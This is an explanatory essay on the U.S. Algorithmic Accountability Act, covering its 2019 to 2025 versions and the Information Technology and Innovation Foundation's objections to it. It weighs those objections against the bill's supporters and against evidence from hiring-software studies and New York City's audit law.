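# ITIF's opposition to the Algorithmic Accountability Act

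## What the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require

The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a U.S. congressional bill that would make larger companies study the effects of the software they use to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules and enforce them. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the bill in April 2019, and revised versions followed in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Wyden presented it in the Congressional Record (2019) as a first step against biased or discriminatory algorithmic decisions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on technology policy, opposed the 2019 bill, arguing that it was too broad and held algorithms to a stricter standard than people.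 ITIF's main critique was the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019).

ITIF dates from 2006 and describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan nonprofit. It holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that public policy should almost always err on the side of encouraging it. Its stated principles are that regulations should cost innovators as little as possible while still meeting reasonable public goals, apply to firms of every size, and not set different requirements for a business than for its competitors just because it operates digitally. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation (the Center) works on data and AI policy. According to *About the Center*, Daniel Castro heads the Center, which has staff in Washington, London and Brussels.

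Corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund this work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Anthropic, Uber, Visa and Walmart, along with several family foundations and one anonymous donor. Many of these companies have revenue far above the Act's threshold, so the Act could regulate them. It is hard to judge how much this matters, because the list gives no amounts and dates from 2026, so it doesn't show who was providing funding when the Center wrote its critique in 2019. ITIF also says that an internal code of ethics protects its editorial independence.

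### The 2019 bill

The first version was S. 1108 in the Senate and H.R. 2231 in the House. It covered any business under the FTC's jurisdiction that averaged more than $50 million in annual receipts over three years or held personal information on more than one million consumers or one million consumer devices. It also covered firms controlled by such businesses, and data brokers of any size (companies that trade in information about people who are not their customers).

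A covered company had to assess only its "high-risk" systems. An automated decision system, in the 2019 wording, was a computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or helps a person make one. There were several routes into the high-risk category, and one was enough:

- The system posed a significant risk to the privacy or security of personal information, or a significant risk of contributing to inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions.
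- It evaluated people extensively, for example by predicting their work performance, health or movements, and the resulting decisions altered their legal rights or otherwise affected them significantly.
- It used sensitive data, such as race, religion or criminal convictions, about a significant number of people.
- It systematically monitored a large public place.
- It met any further criterion that the FTC chose to add.

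The Center for Data Innovation called this definition broad, which is a fair description. The list did not limit the duty to particular industries or kinds of decision. The first criterion could also be easy to meet. The Library of Congress summary in ProPublica's *H.R.2231* describes a system as high-risk if it "may contribute to inaccuracy, bias, or discrimination". The bill itself required the risk to be significant, but it left the FTC to decide what counted as significant.

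The bill would require companies to study their systems and how they were developed. In each impact assessment, a company must describe the system's design, its training data (the examples from which the system learned) and its purpose. The company must weigh benefits against costs in light of that purpose, taking into account how long it stores the data, what consumers can find out about the system, and whether they can correct or object to its results. It must also assess the risks to privacy and of biased or inaccurate decisions, and explain how it will reduce them. Companies would have to assess new systems before using them, and existing ones as often as the FTC thought necessary, consulting independent auditors and technology experts if reasonably possible. The bill would also require data protection impact assessments, as its long title in the Congressional Record indicates, to examine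 how well a company's information systems protect personal data.

The bill would have required a company to "reasonably address" the results of its assessment in a timely manner, but did not define that phrase. The company alone would have decided whether to publish the assessment, and it would not have had to report regularly to the FTC. The agency would mostly have learned what an assessment contained by opening an investigation. A violation would have counted as an unfair or deceptive act, which the FTC can already punish, and state attorneys general could also have sued.

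### The redesign of 2022

The sponsors introduced a new, much longer version of the bill on 3 February 2022, numbered S. 3572 in the Senate and H.R. 6580 in the House (Privacy World, 2022). The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 2892, has the same substance, and the details below follow its wording.

The "critical decision" replaced the high-risk categories. It is a decision with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to, or the cost, terms or availability of, education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services. The FTC may add comparable services by rule. An automated decision system is now any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", apart from background technology such as web hosting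 and data storage. When a company uses such a system to make a critical decision, the whole procedure, including any people involved, is an "augmented critical decision process". The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* from Senator Baldwin's office defines that term in the same words for the 2022 bill.

The later bills are narrower than the 2019 bill in one respect. Under the 2019 bill, a shopping centre that tracked visitors with cameras could have been running a high-risk system simply because it monitored a large public place, whereas the later bills cover the cameras only if they feed into a critical decision. The definition of the software is still very broad and includes basic statistical formulas as well as large machine-learning models.

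The bill also changed which companies the Act covers. A covered entity must now use an augmented critical decision process and meet one of three size thresholds: more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or the use of identifying information on more than one million consumers, households or devices to develop or deploy automated systems. The last threshold is narrower than in 2019, when holding the data was enough. The bill also added smaller companies, those with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, if they supply a system that they expect a larger covered company to use for critical decisions. The FTC would adjust the dollar figures for inflation, and a company that drops below a threshold would stay covered for three years.

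Assessment became an "ongoing study and evaluation" before and after a system goes into use. Each company could keep the full assessment internal, but would send the FTC a summary report before launching a new system and another every year. The FTC would use these reports to publish an annual account of broad trends. It would also include a limited part of each report in a searchable public repository, updated every quarter.

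The bill would create a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC and require the agency's chair to appoint at least 50 people within two years. It would also allow, but not require, the chair to appoint 25 more to the enforcement division of the existing Bureau of Consumer Protection. Some accounts therefore put the number of new staff at 50 and others at 75. The bill authorises "such sums as are necessary" to pay for them, leaving Congress to decide the amount later.

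The FTC would have two years to write its rules, and the rules would take effect two years after that. If the agency used all its time, companies would have no duties until four years after the bill became law.

### One company's path through the procedure

The Act would apply to a company with a steady $60 million in yearly revenue that used software to score job applicants so that its recruiters read only the top fifth of applications. Employment is on the Act's list of critical decisions, and the score serves as a basis for choosing whom to interview, so the hiring procedure is covered even though a recruiter makes the final choice. The company's receipts also exceed the $50 million threshold. Because the test uses a three-year average, a company that had grown from $30 million to $40 million to $60 million would average about $43 million and fall below the threshold, though its equity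 value or the data it uses could still bring it under the Act.

Suppose the company licenses the software from a developer with $8 million in revenue. The company has to tell the developer that it is a covered entity. Because the developer sells a hiring product to a firm of this size, it is then covered too and has to assess the software. The company has to assess both the software and the hiring process around it. A developer with $3 million in revenue and little equity value would have no duties under the bill, and the company might struggle to get technical details from it. The bill allows for this by requiring each part of the assessment only "to the extent possible", though a company that cannot complete a part has to record the reason.

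Before launching the software, the employer would have to describe how recruiters sorted applications without it, any harms or failures it knows of in that process, and why it wants the change. The 2019 bill did not require a comparison with the old process. The employer would also have to consult its own staff and, as far as possible, outsiders such as advocates for affected groups, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why.

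The company must then decide what counts as a successful score, test the software on benchmark data or past applications, and later compare those results with how it performs in real use. It must check whether performance differs by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, alone or in combination, where it has the information. If it lacks such data and estimates them from something else, such as applicants' ZIP codes, it must explain the method. It must also document where the training data came from and how representative they are. Finally, it must evaluate how far applicants receive notice of the software, can opt out of it, and can contest a rejection, though the bill does not itself require the company to offer these things.

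Suppose tests show that the software passes qualified applicants over 50 at half the rate of equally qualified younger ones. The company would have to attempt to eliminate or mitigate the harm in a timely manner. It could stop using the software or have the developer retrain it. If it left some of the harm in place, it would have to document its reasons, including the compelling, non-discriminatory interest that justifies doing so and why no other means would serve that interest.

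The company next sends its first summary report to the FTC. The report covers the purpose of the software, the test results, the differences between groups, the likely harms and the steps taken against them. The company can switch the software on without waiting for the FTC's approval. It reports again each year and keeps the underlying records for three years after it stops using the software.

A rejected applicant would find less information in the public repository than the FTC has. Each entry must give the company's name, the decision the software helps make, any publicly stated prohibited uses, the data sources and types of performance measure where possible, and a link to any page on how to appeal or opt out. It need not include the differences between age groups. If the company skipped the assessment, the FTC could seek penalties under its existing statute. A state attorney general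 could also sue on behalf of residents, but the bill does not give the applicant a right to sue.

### The 2025 bills

Wyden introduced S. 2164 on 25 June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) is in substance the same as the 2023 bill, with the same long title, definition of an automated decision system, and duties to assess and report. PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, a bill tracker's summary, gives the same $50 million threshold.

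Clarke's H.R. 5511 followed on 19 September. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) called the Senate bill its companion, meaning a matching bill in the other chamber, but the two do not match exactly. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) mentions impact assessments of "certain algorithms", while the Senate title mentions automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes.

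| Version | Bills | What needs an assessment | Main size tests | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | S. 1108, H.R. 2231 | High-risk systems | $50 million in receipts, or data on one million consumers or devices | The company decides |
| 2022 | S. 3572, H.R. 6580 | Systems used for critical decisions | $50 million in receipts, $250 million in equity, or use of data on one million people, households or devices; $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity for suppliers | The FTC receives summaries; the public sees part of them |
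| 2023 | S. 2892 (Senate) | As in 2022 | As in 2022 | As in 2022 |
| 2025 | S. 2164, H.R. 5511 | Senate: as in 2022. House: "covered algorithms" | As in 2022 | As in 2022 |

The new title reflects a new definition. Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, an automated summary of the House bill, describes a covered algorithm as a computational process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques and affects consequential actions, such as ranking information or making decisions. The size thresholds, reports, repository and staff numbers in the summary match those in the 2023 version.

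If the summary is accurate, the two bills would treat most modern hiring software the same way but differ on simpler programs. Suppose the $60 million company replaced its scoring system with a short script that rejects every applicant with a gap of more than six months between jobs. The company would have to assess the script under the Senate bill, because the script uses computation and its result is the basis for an employment decision. The script would probably fall outside the House bill, because it involves no machine learning, unless the FTC read "similar techniques" broadly. It could still do a good deal of harm, for instance to people who stopped work to care for a child.

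## ITIF's case against the bill and its alternative

ITIF objected to the Act on 10 April 2019, the day the sponsors introduced it. Daniel Castro, then ITIF's vice president, told Reuters that holding algorithms to a higher standard implied, wrongly in Castro's view, that automated decisions were "inherently less trustworthy or more dangerous than human ones", and that it would "stigmatize and discourage AI use" (Dastin, 2019, *U.S. lawmakers propose bill to fight bias in tech companies' algorithms*). Castro told the Associated Press that if a decision could seriously harm consumers, it should make "no difference whether an algorithm or a person makes that ..." (*Democrats Want Feds to Target the 'Black Box' of AI*, 2019). The same article reported two narrower complaints, that the bill unfairly targeted big companies and that it would hurt product development if every minor software update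 needed a new assessment. The Associated Press described ITIF as backed by companies including Google and Amazon, and Dastin noted the industry representatives on its board.

Joshua New, a policy analyst, wrote the Center for Data Innovation's longer critique that September. It repeats some of Castro's sentences and also objects that companies could keep their assessments private and that the bill's high-risk definitions covered harmless uses of data.

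### Why single out algorithms?

New's main objection was that the bill covered only automated decisions. A wrongly rejected loan applicant suffers the same loss whether a program or a loan officer made the mistake, so New argued that a decision risky enough to need an assessment needs one either way. A duty that applies only to software also lets companies avoid it by having people make the decisions. New and Castro (2018), in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, had made this point about the European Union's data protection law, which they thought let companies "use humans instead of algorithms to skirt the law". An employer covered by the Act could likewise avoid assessments by replacing its scoring software with recruiters' own judgment.

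This would be a bad result if the recruiters were more biased than the software, and they might be. New and Castro cited research showing that taxi drivers often pass people by because of their race, and that employers may reject qualified applicants with African-American-sounding names. The Center for Data Innovation (2023) gave a more detailed example in comments to the Commerce Department. Boston's public schools had staggered their start times by hand, which mostly gave the later starts to wealthier and whiter schools. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an algorithm that would have given 54% of students in every ethnic group a start between 8 and 9 a.m., while cutting 50 of the district's 650 buses. Parents protested the disruption to family schedules, and the district dropped the plan. The case is good evidence that software can be fairer than the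 people it replaces, but weaker evidence about the Act, because no assessment requirement was involved.

In their 2018 report, New and Castro accepted that software differs from people in scale. They compared a loan officer who handles a handful of applications a week with a flawed algorithm that misjudges hundreds across a bank branch, and agreed that the increased risk warranted more regulatory scrutiny. They added that a flawed human process can also do great damage, as when banks lent to people with little or no proof of income before the 2008 financial crisis. New's 2019 article doesn't mention scale. Its claim that automated decisions are no more dangerous than human ones could still be true of individual decisions, but the Act would have companies assess whole systems, where the number of decisions matters a great deal.

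### The other four objections

Developers release test versions, make small fixes and add features, often over many rounds. New argued that companies could not feasibly carry out a new assessment for every minor update, and that the bill gave no guidance on fitting assessments into this cycle. The bill did not clearly require an assessment for every update. That was a worst case, since the FTC would have set the schedule for reassessments. New was right that the text was unclear, for instance about whether retraining a model on fresh data would produce a new system.

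New also saw no reason to exempt most companies because of their size. If a decision can seriously harm people, the company's revenue seems irrelevant. Castro had presented the threshold as unfair to large companies, while New presented it as a gap in consumer protection. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, Castro (2023) later connected the two complaints by arguing that lawmakers exempt small firms because they know that compliance is expensive and that a bill covering only large firms is easier to pass. He proposed reducing the burden for everyone and then applying the same rules to all.

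New wanted a stronger publication requirement than the sponsors did. Companies would have had to publish general information about what they did, with proprietary details removed. Few consumers would read these documents, but an organisation such as Consumer Reports could turn them into simple recommendations, giving companies a reason to compete on safety. The 2018 report opposed general transparency mandates, but most of its objections concerned source code: competitors could copy it, website owners could use it to manipulate search rankings, and even experts might not understand it. A redacted summary would avoid most of these problems.

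The last objection was that the 2019 bill defined high-risk systems too broadly. New's example was a clothing retailer that uses the number of men and women among its customers to decide how much floor space to give certain items. Sensitive data alone could make a system high-risk under the bill, so the retailer might have had to assess a harmless use of data. The example is strongest against the bill's data protection assessments, which could be required even if a system made no decisions about anyone. It doesn't apply to the later bills' assessments of critical decisions, because floor space doesn't affect access to a job, a loan or the other listed services.

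### Accountability after harm

New would have preferred Congress to study the subject longer before legislating. The Center's 2018 report had already proposed a general alternative, which places responsibility on the operator, the party that deploys an algorithm. If a bank scores loan applicants with a program that another firm wrote, the bank is the operator. New and Castro reasoned that a biased program harms nobody until someone uses it, and that the operator makes the choices that matter most to the public.

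They define an accountable operator as one with controls that let it check that the system works as intended, and find and correct harmful results. The operator can choose the controls that suit the case. For example, a bank might use confidence measures so that when its fraud detector is only 80% sure a payment is fraudulent, a person reviews the payment before the bank blocks it. Impact assessments are one more control, alongside bias testing and error analysis, and operators should keep using such methods as long as the system runs.

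Regulators would intervene when an operator broke an existing law and caused significant harm. They would examine whether the operator had serious controls to verify that the system worked as intended, and then whether the operator could detect and fix the harm. Carelessness at either stage would bring a heavier penalty. If the operator had taken all reasonable steps and the system still caused harm, the regulator would weigh that harm against the system's benefits, much as the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfair business practices does.

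New and Castro called this a "sliding scale", with little or no penalty for unintentional and harmless actions and severe penalties for intentional and harmful ones. Most cases of biased software would probably fall in between, because the company hurt people without meaning to discriminate. The penalty would then depend largely on how careful the company had been.

The case for waiting until harm occurs relies on market incentives. A bank loses money when it refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, so it has a reason to remove errors. New and Castro admitted that these incentives do not always work. A court system suffers little when a biased algorithm denies someone parole, and they supported mandatory impact assessments for public agencies making decisions with high social or economic stakes. They also described an online jobs board whose advertising algorithm ignores race but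 uses ZIP codes, and so favours one racial group. The public, regulators and even the operator might not notice the bias, and the operator has little financial reason to look for it.

That last example is a problem for their approach. Penalties after the fact can deter a company only if someone is likely to find the harm, and in this case they say that perhaps nobody will. The Act would require a large jobs board to look for such harm. But they rejected "blanket mandates for algorithms" and preferred narrow rules for particular sectors.

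### Two lenders under New's amendment

New's amendment would have brought some of this approach into the bill. The FTC would publish guidance and best practices for impact assessments, and companies could choose whether to do one. Those that did would get some protection from liability. If the FTC later found that an automated system had harmed consumers, a company with an adequate assessment would have "the presumption of no ill-intent" and could get time, such as 30 or 60 days, to fix the system.

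Suppose two lenders use similar software, and each wrongly refuses 200 qualified applicants a week, most of them from one ethnic group. Lender A assessed its software in line with the FTC's guidance before launch but missed the problem, because its test data included few people from that group. Lender B did not assess its software. The FTC investigates both after receiving complaints.

The FTC would first judge the quality of Lender A's assessment. If it met the guidance, the FTC would presume that the lender meant no harm and could give it 60 days to correct the software. The lender would apparently face no enforcement action if it did so in time, but the FTC could act if it missed the deadline. Lender B would get neither the presumption nor the extra time, so the FTC could act against it immediately. Under the 2018 framework, its lack of controls would also count towards a heavier penalty.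 A lender with a poor assessment would be in the same position as Lender B.

New thought this would give companies a strong incentive to do good assessments, and it probably would if they expected the FTC to investigate. The extra time might be worth more to Lender A than the presumption, since the FTC can find a practice unfair without proving bad intent. But if Lender A kept using the software for the full 60 days, it would wrongly refuse about 1,700 more people. New did not say whether the lender would have to stop using the software in the meantime or compensate the people it had already refused.

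New also did not propose suspending other laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they turned someone down, and New and Castro stressed that this applies whether or not the lender uses an algorithm. Lender A would therefore still be breaking the law if it could not explain its refusals, however good its assessment was.

Under the bill as written, if the software was high-risk and Lender B was large enough, using it without an assessment would have been a violation even if it harmed nobody. Under New's amendment, the missing assessment would matter only once the FTC found harm. That would spare a careful lender with sound software some paperwork, but Lender B would never have to look for the problem. A refused applicant is unlikely to spot the pattern because they see only one refusal.

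### Too broad and too narrow

New called the bill "salvageable" if Congress held companies accountable for monitoring their algorithms and reducing harm instead of burdening them with new rules. This description is generous, because the amendment would remove the bill's central requirement.

The objections also seem to be in some tension, though they are compatible in principle. New found the bill too broad, yet faulted it for leaving out human decisions and small firms and for not requiring publication. Congress could pass a law that covered only a few high-stakes decisions, such as lending and hiring, but applied to every firm and every method of deciding. That law would leave the clothing retailer alone, but it would reach far more businesses than the Act. A restaurant with ten employees might have to assess how its manager chooses waiters.

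ITIF probably did not want such a law. New wrote that lawmakers were unlikely to extend the bill to human decisions, and the amendment would not do so. The 2018 report noted that taxi drivers "understandably" do not have to report why they drove past someone, and that employers do not have to publish notes on every résumé. If such duties are excessive for people, equal treatment is mostly a reason not to impose them on algorithms either.

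The amendment also does little about the other gaps New identified. It would end the unequal treatment of large and small firms by making assessments voluntary for all. New did not list publication among the conditions for liability protection, though New argued earlier in the article that it would help consumers. New may have been offering what seemed achievable, but the compromise keeps the parts of the critique that would reduce companies' duties and drops most of those that would add to them.

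### ITIF's position since 2019

New's article addresses a version of the bill that its sponsors have since replaced. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), from Representative Yvette Clarke's office, lists greater clarity about which algorithms and companies are covered among the new version's improvements. ITIF does not appear to have published a direct response to the 2022, 2023 or 2025 bills, but it has restated its general position several times, which gives some idea of what it would dislike in them.

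The closest comparison is a District of Columbia bill, the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021. Castro opposed it in September 2022 in *Testimony Before the DC Committee on Government Operations and Facilities*, arguing that civil rights laws already prohibited discrimination by algorithm and that the government should enforce and strengthen them. Castro wanted any disclosure rules to cover both human and automated decisions. Castro also said the bill's audits would be "extraordinarily burdensome", especially for suppliers, who may not know how a customer uses their product, and warned that letting individuals sue would invite frivolous cases.

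Much of this would also apply to the later versions of the Act, but the warning about lawsuits would not, because those versions give individuals no right to sue.

Castro's ten principles of February 2023, whose main text does not mention the Act, include "avoid pro-human biases", a general form of New's main objection. They also include regulating sectors instead of technologies, treating firms equally, and "regulate performance, not process". Castro illustrated the last principle with credit scoring, saying that a regulator should not tell lenders to train their models on diverse data, but could require them to validate that the models assess risk accurately for all protected classes. The later versions of the Act prescribe a good deal of process, but their tests for differences between groups are close to what Castro recommended for lenders. The main differences are that Castro wanted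 such rules written sector by sector, and that the Act sets no minimum standard of performance.

In June 2023 the Center for Data Innovation told the Commerce Department that the real barrier to accountability was regulators' failure to sufficiently clarify how existing laws applied, not the lack of a federal AI law. It also argued that no audit could rely on one fixed definition of fairness. One housing authority might use software to minimise the total number of evictions, while another might give the family most at risk all the help it needs before moving on to the next. Both programs could work perfectly and still help different people. This is a fair point against a law that imposes a single measure of fairness, but the Act does not impose one, and its later versions leave companies to define successful performance.

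The same comments contain a newer argument about many companies using the same system. More than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one vendor's tools to screen résumés. The Center for Data Innovation cited research suggesting that companies could make more hiring errors overall by sharing one tool, even the most accurate one available. If employers all use the same ranking, a good candidate whom it wrongly ranks low loses the chance that the next employer's separate ranking would have offered. The Center concluded that rushing to impose duties on individual companies might make outcomes less fair. But the research also gives a reason to treat algorithms differently from people, since recruiters at different companies are less likely to make identical mistakes.

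ITIF made two more statements to the Senate that autumn, one before and one after the 2023 bill was introduced on 21 September. *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Omaar, 2023), submitted nine days before the bill's introduction, repeated New's argument about human and automated decisions almost word for word. It did not mention the Act, and it set aside lending and employment decisions, two of the areas the Act covers, as outside the subcommittee's scope.

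*AI* (Castro 2023), a briefing for a Senate forum on privacy and liability, also did not mention the Act, though the new bill had been introduced seven weeks earlier. Castro again argued that liability should fall on operators, with heavier penalties for negligence than for harm caused in good faith. He said that the developer of a general-purpose language model is poorly placed to foresee the risks of every product that others build with it. This reasoning is weaker for the suppliers that the later bills cover, because a firm that sells software for screening job applicants knows much more about how its customers will use it than the developer of a general-purpose model does.

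## The supporters' case and the points of disagreement

ITIF took the Act to imply that automated decisions are more dangerous than human ones. Wyden made a more modest claim in the speech printed in the Congressional Record, telling the Senate that algorithms "can be as discriminatory as the humans they have begun to replace", since people write them and supply their data. Wyden denied wanting to hinder companies from adopting the technology, but complained that they were doing far too little to check it.

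The supporters' best reason for a law that covers only software is that a flawed program can repeat the same error for everyone it processes, often without anyone outside the company noticing. In the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Booker cited hospital software that understates the health needs of Black patients, who have no way to see that it does. The sponsors' 2019 press release, quoted in MacCarthy's *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), described "houses that you never know are for sale" and job opportunities that never appear, which people can't complain about because they don't know what they missed.

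Regulators have the same difficulty, because they often don't know which companies use such software. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued in *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) that the bill would create a "critical baseline of understanding" of where algorithms affect people's lives. This is a strong argument against ITIF's alternative, which relies on regulators finding out about harm after it has happened. EPIC has supported the Act since 2019 and has also endorsed the latest version (EPIC, 2025).

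Clarke made a weaker argument in 2023, saying that lines of code could no longer "remain exempt from our anti-discrimination laws". Code was never exempt from these laws, as MacCarthy had pointed out four years earlier, when the sponsors first made the claim. MacCarthy noted that the federal housing department was already using the Fair Housing Act against Facebook's targeted housing ads. MacCarthy thought the bill would matter more where existing law is unclear, for instance on whether it is illegal to show women fewer ads for high-paying jobs. But the 2019 bill didn't settle such cases, and left the FTC to define bias, discrimination and unfairness.

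Some supporters thought the bill was too weak. The law scholars Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst called it a good start in their New York Times article *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, but doubted that it was strong enough to hold companies accountable. According to MacCarthy's summary, they wanted more enforcement, a clearer statement that algorithmic bias is illegal, more public input and more disclosure, perhaps through an FTC report. The 2022 version of the bill added the FTC report and some consultation, but did not make biased software illegal in itself.

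Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, judged the new version stronger because it made reporting mandatory and gave companies a structure to follow. Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, called it pragmatic but worried about loose wording. The bill tells companies to look for differences in "performance" between groups without defining the word. A lender could approve the same share of applicants from every group, give one group smaller loans, and report no difference. The lender could also avoid comparing racial groups by no longer collecting data on race, since the bill requires the comparison only where the company has the information.

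### Do automated decisions need their own rules?

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game play of at least 50 current employees, using random profiles from its database for comparison. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

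Under a rule of thumb that U.S. regulators use to spot discrimination, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the standard. When the researchers looked at each job separately, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants fell short by a statistically significant margin. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions with such a shortfall, and the figure for Asian applicants was about 15%. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

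ITIF never denied that software can discriminate, so these figures alone don't show that it needs separate rules. The study's other main finding is more relevant to that question. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. There, the rate of repeated rejection was very close to what they predicted by assuming that each employer decided independently.

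This supports the view that shared software can shut the same person out of many jobs in a way that separate recruiters don't. But the comparison is imperfect, because experiments of that kind use invented applicants, who probably differ from one another less than real people do, and a weak real candidate may fail everywhere for good reason. The researchers did not test whether the games predict success at work. Their data are game scores from before 2023, so they are a poor guide to the language models that can now read résumés.

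A single employer's assessment would cover only that employer's applicants, so it would not reveal this kind of repeated rejection. A vendor's assessment might reveal it, which is a reason for the Act to cover suppliers, as its later versions do.

Since 2022 the bill has also partly met ITIF's demand for equal treatment, because it would require companies to evaluate the process that new software replaces. Mökander and colleagues praised this requirement because people and software each have their own weaknesses, and judging one fairly means comparing it with the other. For example, if an employer's recruiters had passed qualified applicants over 50 at 50% of the rate for younger ones, and its new software raised that figure to 70%, the comparison would show that the software was an improvement.

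But the employer has to report only the harms it knows about, and it may not know of any if it never measured its recruiters' decisions. An employer that keeps using recruiters instead of buying software doesn't have to evaluate anything. The later versions therefore only partly address ITIF's main objection.

An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Several employers would have both recruiters and software screen the same applications, then interview a random sample of the people each had rejected. If the software made fewer mistakes, treated groups more equally and did not reject the same good candidates at every company, there would be little reason to regulate it more strictly than recruiters.

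### Is the scope too broad?

Under the 2019 definitions, the clothing retailer in the Center for Data Innovation's example would have needed at least a data protection assessment if it was large enough and kept records of individual customers' gender. The program that turns those records into a floor plan might also have needed a full assessment, if moving the menswear counts as affecting consumers. A retailer that used only anonymous head counts would probably have needed neither assessment.

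The 2022 definitions don't require an assessment of the floor plan, so the later versions of the bill answer ITIF's objection in the example it gave. The same retailer would still have to assess a program that approves customers for a store credit card, and probably one that sets employees' shifts, since the definitions include "workers management".

Hotel pricing is a less clear case. The list also includes short-term lodging, so a hotel chain's program that raises prices on busy weekends affects the cost of a listed service. The program needs an assessment only if its effect on a guest's life is "material", and the 2025 Senate bill leaves the FTC to define what counts as affecting cost or access. The 2019 version was much broader. MacCarthy thought it covered search engines, ad targeting and the software that social media companies use to remove hate speech.

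Mökander and colleagues defend the broad definition of software, as opposed to the list of decisions. They argue that the definition spares regulators from debating what counts as artificial intelligence and won't become outdated when the technology changes. Their reasoning counts against the 2025 House bill, which appears to cover only AI and similar techniques.

The FTC could test the definition's scope by asking a sample of companies to list every program that meets it. If most entries were price lists and shift schedules that were unlikely to harm anyone, ITIF would have a good case for narrowing the definition further.

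### Updates, small firms and publication

The later versions of the bill partly address the objection about software updates. Reports are due only at launch and once a year, so a developer that releases weekly updates would not have to file a report for each one. The FTC must also consider the administrative burden and the fact that some tests are possible only at certain stages of development. But the text still has no rule for deciding when an updated system becomes a new one. Draft FTC rules with worked examples would show whether the problem remains.

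The bill partly meets the objection about small firms for suppliers, but not for the companies that make the decisions. A lender with $40 million in receipts, a modest equity value and data on 200,000 people could write its own credit-scoring program and never assess it, though it could send the FTC a voluntary report. Mökander and colleagues also dislike this exemption. They prefer the European Union's approach of setting the same requirements for everyone while helping small companies with the cost. Castro later proposed something similar. It would help to compare the cost of an assessment for a firm of that size with the number of people its errors affect.

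The later versions also partly meet the objection about publication, but the public repository can leave out the differences between groups, which a rejected applicant would probably most want to know. New had expected Consumer Reports to turn published assessments into advice. The organization endorsed the 2022 bill as a foundation for identifying whom these technologies affect, according to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2022). A simple test would be to give Consumer Reports staff sample repository entries for two competing products and see whether they could tell which was safer.

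### Assessments in advance or penalties afterwards?

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a trial of the Act's approach. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tool has had an independent bias audit in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8, though the law sets no minimum ratio.

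Few employers have published an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audits and 12 notices. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

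It is hard to tell how many of the other employers broke the law. The law applies only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains, and employers judge that for themselves. A missing audit may therefore mean a violation or a tool that the law doesn't cover, the problem that gives Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) its name.

The published results look good, but they may not be representative. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. The researchers whose work Consumer Reports describes suspected that employers were withholding bad results, because a published audit showing bias could attract lawsuits. A company's lawyers might well advise that ignoring the law was safer than complying. This somewhat supports ITIF's proposal to protect companies that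 carry out honest assessments.

Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool passes 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 Black applicants who state their race, for a ratio of 0.9. If it passes only 25 of another 100 Black applicants who leave the question blank, the true ratio is 0.7. Combining results for different jobs can hide disparities too. Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told Dunham that a model could favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

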